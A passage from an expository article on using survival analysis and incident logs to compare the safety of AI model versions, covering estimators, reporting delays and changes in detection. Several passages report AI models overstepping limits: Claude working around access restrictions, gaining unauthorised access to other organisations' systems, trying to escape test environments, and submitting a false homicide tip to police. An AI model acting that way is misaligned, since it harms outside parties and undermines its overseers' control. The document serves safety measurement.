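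The six-row log illustrates the remaining steps without weights. Over three months, the old version's curve is at 1 for one month and at 0.75 for two, so the risk is 25% and the mean incident-free time is 1 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.5 months. The new version's curve is at 1 for two months and at 0.5 for one, so the risk is 50% and the mean incident-free time is also 2.5 months. Dividing risk by mean incident-free time gives an average hazard of 0.25/2.5 = 0.10 per month for the old version and 0.50/2.5 = 0.20 per month for the new one. The new version has twice the risk and twice the average hazard, but the mean incident-free times are equal because its incident came later.

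When high-risk accounts leave or start late more often than others, the analyst multiplies the treatment weights by censoring weights. In a log the size of the constructed one, the 95% interval for the three-month risk ratio of 0.56 would be about 0.38 to 0.83.

Xiong, Schrag and colleagues (2024) tested six ways of adjusting survival curves on simulated data with 300 subjects in *Comparative effectiveness research with average hazard for censored time-to-event outcomes*. Without adjustment, the estimated difference in average hazards was 26 to 28% too small. Kaplan–Meier curves with treatment weights gave an estimate within about 2% of the true difference when the propensity model was correct, but 13 to 15% too small when the model left out one important characteristic. A doubly robust method stayed within 1.4% if either the propensity model or the outcome model was correct, but did no better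 than the other methods when both models left out the same characteristic.

They also analysed 137 cancer patients who had themselves chosen between two kinds of blood thinner, much as customers choose a version. Before adjustment, the average hazard of death over six months was 0.039 per month with one kind and 0.079 with the other. Much of this gap came from differences between the patients who chose each kind, since doubly robust adjustment changed the hazards to 0.032 and 0.046, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of −0.048 to 0.020.

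### A doubly robust average hazard and the melanoma study

Meng and colleagues developed a doubly robust estimator of the average hazard that allows machine learning for every model it uses. The analyst fits three models, which predict the version an account chooses, its probability of still being observed, and its survival curve on each version. The corrected curve for one version is

S(t) = average over all accounts of Ŝᵢ(t) × [1 − wᵢMᵢ(t)]

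Mᵢ(t) = sum over times u up to t of (observed − expected incidents at u) / [Ŝᵢ(u)Gᵢ(u)]

Ŝᵢ is the account's predicted curve on that version, Gᵢ is the account's probability of still being observed, and wᵢ is its treatment weight, which is zero if the account was on the other version. If a group of accounts has more incidents than the model predicted, M is positive on average and the correction lowers the curve. As in Luo and colleagues' method, either the incident model or both of the models used for Gᵢ and wᵢ must be correct. The analyst then calculates the average hazard from the corrected curve.

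The estimator relies on the same assumptions as treatment and censoring weights. As published, it assumes that censoring depends only on the model version and the starting characteristics, so it does not handle customers who leave after a near miss.

Meng and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets at each of five sizes from 500 to 1,500 subjects and compared average hazards over 12 months. The doubly robust estimator had less bias and better coverage than estimates from a Cox model or from outcome predictions alone, especially when the hazards were not proportional. It did substantially worse in a scenario where the learning methods could model neither the outcomes nor the censoring.

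They then applied the estimator to older Americans with advanced melanoma, using cancer registries linked to claims from Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The patients were diagnosed between 2014 and 2021 and had started immunotherapy with ipilimumab, nivolumab, or both together. The claims data ended in 2022, so the latest patients had much less follow-up than the earliest. The analysis adjusted for age, other illnesses, recent hospital stays, poverty in the patient's area and several other characteristics.

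| Comparison | Ratio of average hazards of death, 24 months | Ratio, 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Both drugs vs ipilimumab | 0.60 (0.39 to 0.90) | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.90) |
| Nivolumab vs ipilimumab | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.89) | 0.56 (0.38 to 0.84) |
| Both drugs vs nivolumab | 1.01 (0.74 to 1.38) | 1.13 (0.78 to 1.63) |

The ratios against ipilimumab barely depend on the window, but they are based on little data. Only 20 ipilimumab patients had at least 24 months of observed survival, and only 15 had at least 36. The other two groups each had about 85 patients at 24 months and 56 at 36. A comparison of model versions can have the same problem, since the group with the fewest accounts near the end of the window largely determines how long the window can be.

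### Every measure needs a window

A common objection to these measures is that the analyst has to choose the window, which can change the result. Qian, Tian and Uno (2026), in *Parametric inference for the average hazard approach in time-to-event analysis*, give an example from a trial of 621 breast cancer patients. The ratio of average hazards for death or worsening of the disease was 0.87 over six months (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.07) and 0.75 over twelve months (0.62 to 0.90). An analyst who picked the window after seeing both results could report either no clear effect or a significant one.

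A Cox ratio also depends on a time window, but the length of follow-up sets that window, and the analyst doesn't have to state it. An explicit window at least lets readers see what the analyst chose. Qian and colleagues advise choosing the window in advance. A safety team could decide before the release to compare versions at 3 months and again at 12, and publish each result when it is available. The change from 0.54 to 0.64 would then not look like a revision of the first figure.

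Chiba objects to windows that end at a time when no event occurred, and argues that the average hazard should be estimated only at observed event times. This hardly matters when incidents are frequent, because the last one falls close to the planned end. But if there are only a handful, Chiba's advice conflicts with fixing the window in advance, because a window that ends at the last incident depends on the data. A fixed window is better for a safety comparison because nobody can adjust it to suit the result.

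A statistical model can extend estimates beyond a short observation window, but the results can depend on the type of curve chosen. In the breast cancer trial, one of the four groups had only 4 of its 128 patients still at risk at month 12 and none after month 13.8. Qian and colleagues fitted standard mathematical curves to each group and extended them. Two types of curve gave nearly the same ratio at 12 months (0.746 and 0.753) but different ratios at 36 months (0.67 and 0.73), where the estimates relied on extrapolation. Their simulations showed good coverage for this method, but only with data generated from the same type of curve they fitted. They recommend naming every group whose curve extends beyond its data and stating that group's longest observed time.

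For the constructed log, that would mean extending the new version's curve from month 3 to month 12. The simplest shape, a constant hazard, would keep the new version's average hazard at 0.0220 for the whole year. Dividing that by the old version's 0.0274 would give 0.80, the same wrong ratio as comparing the plain rates.

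## What the incident records of AI systems allow

All of these methods need a log that covers each account from its first day on a version. Developers can keep one for their own customers. Outsiders have to rely on news reports, filings that regulators require, and the figures developers choose to publish.

### A public database against mandatory reports

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mostly on news coverage, held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared its entries on self-driving cars with California's official collision reports to find out how closely the database follows real events. Companies that test such cars on the state's public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total autonomous miles once a year, or face penalties. Few other AI systems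 have either a mandatory count of incidents or a public measure of use.

Between January 2019 and February 2025, the database gained at most 4 self-driving incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12. Shifting the database series by two months to allow for late coverage raised the correlation only to 0.20, and no shift of up to six months gave a statistically significant correlation.

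Abraham and colleagues then sorted the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion" and "rare and mitigated", using each record separately. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would match 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Part of the disagreement is built into the method. The database had no incident at all in 54% of the months, which puts them in a phase that the state's reports never produced, so these months could not match. In the remaining months, the phases agree about one time in three, compared with about one in five by chance. That is still weak. (The paper counts 85 months in this period, although its dates span 74, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

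People who knew the industry learned more from the database. They could tell from the text of its reports when the company Cruise began driving in California and when it stopped. But these dates mark changes in how many self-driving cars were on the road, not in how safe each car was.

From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer. Without the state's mileage figures, nobody could have calculated the rate.

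News coverage may also skew comparisons between model versions, because journalists probably pay more attention to a new release than to a version that has been in service for a year. An incident involving the new release may therefore be more likely to enter the database.

### Why mandatory reports are not enough either

Complete reporting alone would not make California's data suitable for comparing systems. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) mainly argues that regulators collect such data to monitor companies, and that people then use it to rank them. The state's reports on disengagements (moments when a test car leaves autonomous mode) are an example. One company may test on quiet roads and another in a city centre, so their disengagement rates depend on the roads as well as the cars. The historical reports also left out testing on private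 roads and outside California.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, requires companies to report qualifying crashes. Some companies have better access to crash information than others, several reports can describe the same crash, and the data don't include miles driven. A car that sends detailed data back to its maker may therefore seem to crash more often than one that doesn't. Similarly, a new model version with better logging may seem to have more incidents than an older one.

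A Waymo study described by Lin and colleagues avoids the problem of missing mileage data. It compared crashes over 7.14 million miles without a human driver with benchmarks for human drivers. The comparison depends on how well those benchmarks match the places and conditions in which Waymo's cars drove, and it can't show whether one version of Waymo's software is safer than another.

A comparison of software versions could use each car as the unit of analysis and miles driven as the time scale. It would need the miles each car drove on each version and the date of every update. If the operator updated the whole fleet in one night, positivity would fail, as it does when a developer upgrades all its customers at once. Severe crashes are also so rare that showing a difference in safety can take hundreds of millions of miles.

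Lin and colleagues propose that anyone making a comparative claim first write what they call an evaluation contract. It specifies the capability the claim is about, the outcome that represents it, what counts as an opportunity for that outcome, where the system operated, how the data were produced, and the comparison group. The contract is a checklist and does not provide a statistical estimator. For a deployment log, the weak point is probably how the data were produced, because a developer often changes its monitoring when it changes its model.

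### Counting harm when nobody has a complete log

Without a complete record, an analyst can still try to estimate use and harm separately. Mengesha and colleagues did this for conversations in which US users seek support about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encourages it or fails to discourage it. Between 2024 and 2025, matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from 8 to 77 in a similar monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD entries left only one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

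For their main estimate, Mengesha and colleagues combined figures on ChatGPT's weekly users, its share of the market and how often its successive default models gave undesired responses.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% |

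Harm rose by two thirds, but harm per conversation fell by almost half. The fall partly reflects newer model versions, so it gives an indirect comparison between versions. The comparison is rough because it assumes that every chatbot's users behave like ChatGPT's and that every chatbot responds as ChatGPT does. Mengesha and colleagues allowed for uncertainty of up to a factor of two in each estimate and calculated a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation was falling. A developer can count its own conversations, so it would not need most of these assumptions.

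### Version comparisons that developers have published

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares an updated GPT-5, trained to respond better to people in distress, with the version released on 15 August 2025. The next table shows the estimated reduction in undesired responses in real use alongside results from automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category.

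| Category | Reduction in real use | Undesired responses in tests, earlier GPT-5 | Undesired responses in tests, updated GPT-5 | Reduction in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 73% | 8% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% | 9% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about 80% | 50% | 3% | 94% |

Both measures favour the update, but by different amounts. One likely reason is that OpenAI's test conversations centred on cases that existing models did not yet handle ideally, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Choosing cases this way favours any new version. If two versions each failed on a random tenth of all cases, and a tester kept only the cases on which the old one had failed, the new one would fail on a tenth of those and seem 90% better.

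The figures from real use count responses, so they can't show how long a customer went without an undesired one. OpenAI also describes no adjustment for differences between the conversations each version handled. The mix may well have changed, because ChatGPT had begun to redirect sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. A version that receives these harder conversations looks less safe than it is. The 65% reduction for self-harm covers both the updated model and other safeguards introduced in the same period, so it can't be attributed to either alone.

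When incidents are rare, a change in the detector can also look like a change in the model. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other messages. Only 31% of the flagged messages would be genuine. If an improved detector halved the false flags, 47% would be genuine. Assuming that no false flag involves a harmful response, the share of flagged messages with one would rise by about half, even if the model had not changed. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

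A different design is to let each model answer prompts drawn from real use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives these error rates:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 (reasoning model) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
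| GPT-5 with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

Giving every model the same prompts removes confounding by customers' choices, but the comparison still depends on whether errors are counted per response or per claim. GPT-5 had 44% fewer responses with a major error than GPT-4o, but only 26% fewer errors per claim. The two measures define an error differently, which may explain part of the gap. GPT-5 also made fewer correct claims per response, so each response gave it fewer chances to be wrong.

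OpenAI also measured deception in conversations representative of real use. TechInformed's *OpenAI launches GPT-5* quotes a statement that puts the rate at 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5's reasoning responses. These are error rates for single responses. Replaying a prompt can't show how a user would have reacted to a different answer, or whether harm would have followed weeks later.

OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the document released with the model, comes closer to separating a safeguard's effect from the effects of other changes between versions. It reports on safe-completions, a training method based on whether the model's output is safe rather than on whether a request should be answered or refused. GPT-5 with reasoning did better than o3 in real use, but the two models differ in many other ways, so OpenAI also ran controlled experiments, which found improved safety too.

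The next table puts these comparisons side by side with the Waymo study and the study of GPT-5-series deployments by Williams and colleagues.

| Comparison | Unit | Exposure | Follow-up | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated GPT-5 and August version | response | difficult conversations in real use | none, each response judged once | none described |
| Factual errors in GPT-5 and earlier models | response or claim | prompts representative of real use | none | common type of prompt |
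| Four GPT-5-series deployments | conversation | about 1.3 million conversations | none, no link between a customer's conversations | none across customers |
| Waymo and human drivers | crash | 7.14 million miles | miles driven | human benchmarks matched to driving conditions |

None of these studies follows individual customers from their first day on a version until their first incident, as survival analysis with treatment weights would require. OpenAI could in principle run such a study on its own logs, since it counts how many users have sensitive conversations in a given week.

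Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around access restrictions or exploited a flaw to run commands on a server. The descriptions help a safety team decide what to count as an incident. But the cases come from tests and the company's own use, so they are not a sample of what happens to customers.

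### Survival analysis in the laboratory

Researchers have applied survival analysis to language models in tests, which avoid most of the difficulties of deployment logs. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, asked nine models 700 questions from 39 subjects. When a model answered correctly, they sent up to eight follow-up messages that tried to change its answer, for example by claiming that experts disagreed. The event was the first incorrect answer, and time was measured in follow-up messages. If the model was still correct after all eight, the conversation was right-censored at that point.

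This design keeps the versions comparable in ways that a rollout can't. Every model receives the same messages, and no conversation stops early because it is going badly. Censoring happens at the same turn for all models, so a three-month-old model gets as much follow-up as a year-old one. The researchers also label every answer, so no failure goes unreported or is reported late.

One imbalance remains because the analysis keeps only conversations that began with a correct answer. A model that knows more will have more of the difficult questions in its sample, and it may be easier to talk out of its answers to those questions. Li and colleagues include difficulty level and subject in their statistical models, which should remove part of this effect. Restricting the analysis to questions that all nine models answered correctly would also address it.

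The results also show that researchers can't assume a constant hazard ratio, even in a laboratory. Li and colleagues found that changes of topic within a conversation clearly violated the proportional hazards assumption. A sudden change from one message to the next sharply raised the hazard, while a large total change since the start of the conversation seemed to lower it. They interpret the lower hazard as a sign that models adapt.

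Depletion could produce the same pattern without any adaptation, because conversations that survive many changes of topic tend to have easier questions or a firmer model.

Laboratory results can't replace a deployment log, because they don't show how often a model will fail in ordinary use. A test may show that a new version withstands twice as many hostile messages as the old one before failing, but the number of incidents this prevents depends on how often real users send such messages, which only the log shows.

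### Incidents that have not reached the log yet

The calculations so far assumed that an incident enters the log as soon as it happens, but the report can take months to arrive. Until then, the account appears in the log as still running without an incident.

Suppose that two versions have the same constant and low rate of incidents, and that the delay between an incident and its report follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m months. For a version whose accounts all started τ months before the cut-off date, the share of incidents already reported is

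share reported = 1 − (m/τ) × [1 − exp(−τ/m)]

With a mean reporting delay of two months, 48% of the incidents involving a 3-month-old version would have been reported so far, compared with 83% for a 12-month-old version. If the two versions were equally safe, dividing reported incidents by time in use would make the newer one seem 42% safer, since 0.48/0.83 = 0.58.

A Cox model makes this error worse because it compares the first three months of each version. The old version's first three months were at least nine months before the cut-off date, so almost all of its incidents from that period have had time to be reported. The new version would seem about 52% safer.

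The next table shows first incidents in the constructed log during the first three months of use, with the same delay applied. Each version has 1,000 accounts after treatment weighting.

| | Old version | New version, safeguard halves every hazard | New version, safeguard has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurred | 114 | 64 | 114 |
| Reported by the cut-off date | 113 | 32 | 58 |
| Reported within three months of the account's start | 58 | 32 | 58 |

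The correct risk ratio is 64/114 = 0.56, but the ratio calculated from the log at the cut-off date is 32/113 = 0.28. The safeguard therefore seems to prevent 72% of incidents instead of 44%, and a safeguard with no effect would seem to prevent almost half.

In the last row of the table, the team ignores every report about an old-version account that arrived after the account's third month. This simple remedy recreates the log as it stood when the old version was as young as the new one is now, so both versions miss about the same share of incidents. The ratio is then 0.54 for the safeguard that works and 1 for the one that doesn't. The remedy requires the log to store the date of each report as well as the date of the incident, and it requires reporting delays to have stayed the same since the old version came out.

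Waiting also helps. If the team extracts the log six months later but still analyses only the first three months of use, the log will contain 97% of the new version's incidents from those months. A developer that has to decide sooner can estimate the number of missing reports, which epidemiologists call nowcasting. In the example, an incident that happened one month before the cut-off date has a 39% chance of having been reported by then, so each reported one counts as about 2.5. Incidents from the last few days would need very large weights, so it is safer to end the window a little earlier.

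Nowcasting needs a good estimate of the reporting delay, but the new version's own reports make the delay look too short because only incidents with short delays have been reported so far. In the example, the reported incidents would show an average delay of 0.8 months, although the true average is 2 months. The team should estimate delays from older incidents whose reports have had time to arrive, or use a method that allows for the missing long delays.

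The distribution of reporting delays matters as well as the mean. In Abraham and colleagues' data on self-driving cars, news-based reports came an average of 170 days after the event. They model the delay with a log-normal distribution, which allows for a few very long delays. If its parameters refer to days, half of the reports arrive within about 17 days, but 12% take more than a year. The log would then contain 60% of the incidents for a 3-month-old version and 77% for a 12-month-old one, so waiting six months would help much less than in the example above. The median delay for deepfake incidents after 2021 was one day, so a delay measured for one kind of incident may be useless for another.

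An incident can stay hidden even when a record of it exists. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages and submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after it was submitted. A log of known incidents extracted in early October might therefore have omitted this one.

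### When detection improves between versions

A developer that finds an incident often improves its monitoring afterwards, so newer versions may be watched more closely. This makes them look less safe by comparison, whereas reporting delay makes them look safer. If the developer notices half of the incidents on the old version and 80% on the new one, two equally safe versions will have a ratio of new to old recorded incident rates of 1.6. At the same detection rates, a safeguard that halves the true rate will seem to prevent only a fifth of incidents. Delay and better detection can also offset each other, so the ratio can look plausible even when both biases are present.

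Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much detection depends on the search. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but the scan missed a group of transcripts. In August, while preparing material for an outside evaluator, the company noticed these transcripts and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched some 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

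When detection methods have changed between versions, the best remedy is to run the current detector over saved transcripts from both versions and date each incident by when it happened. Where privacy rules or storage costs prevent this, the developer can keep running the old detector alongside the new one and count only the incidents the old one catches. It can also have people review a random sample of conversations from each version to estimate how many incidents each detector misses.

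Some detectors intervene in the events they detect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that recognises when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. With such a classifier in place, a log of completed actions would contain fewer incidents, but a log of alerts might contain more. A team comparing two versions has to define an incident in a way that fits both, for example as any attempt, blocked or not.

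New versions can also be harder to monitor at first, because they have less traffic. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) examined 156 serious outages and other failures in Microsoft's systems for running AI models between April and June 2025, about 74% of which were detected by automatic monitoring. They list late detection because of low traffic as one cause of operational failures. These were reliability problems, not safety incidents, but a detector that relies on an unusual number of errors would have the same difficulty with both.

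In the developer's internal log, staff recorded timestamps, severity and affected services for each incident. Engineers labelled the causes of a sample of incidents twice, with a kappa of 0.89 for agreement between the two sets of labels. Reasoning models accounted for a quarter of the incidents, but judging their reliability also requires knowing their share of requests.

### When a reporting duty starts between two launches

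Laws can change how many incidents are recorded. The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to report serious incidents. Mengesha and colleagues describe California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, as narrower still. It applies to a handful of developers and covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. A similar New York law applies from 2027. Neither state requires the reports to be public, and the EU rules do not require authorities to combine or publish the reports they receive, so outsiders will gain little data for comparing versions.

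The effect could be larger inside a company, because a developer that must report serious incidents has good reason to look for them and to ask its customers about them. Suppose a reporting duty takes effect between the launches of the old and new versions, and it raises the share of incidents that customers report from 40% to 80%. A comparison of each version's first three months would then show a ratio of 1 between their incident rates, even if a safeguard in the new version had halved the true rate.

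If customers are still starting on the old version, the team can estimate the size of this change by comparing accounts that began on it before the reporting duty took effect with similar accounts that began on it afterwards. If the later group reports twice as many incidents and the threats have stayed the same, the duty probably caused the increase. It is better to compare the two versions using only accounts that started after the duty took effect, since the same rules apply to all of them. If the old version no longer accepts new customers, the team can limit the comparison to incidents so serious that customers would have reported them with or without the duty, though there may be very few of these.

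Reporting rules can also change what a report contains. California has revised its requirements for self-driving cars to go beyond disengagements, and Lin and colleagues note that test drives and commercial services have had different reporting duties. When a system moves from testing to commercial service, its reporting rules therefore change at the same time as its customers do. A developer can prepare for this by storing the facts of each incident (what happened, when, how severe it was and who noticed it) separately from its legal category. The developer can then apply one definition to both versions, whichever law was in force when each came out.
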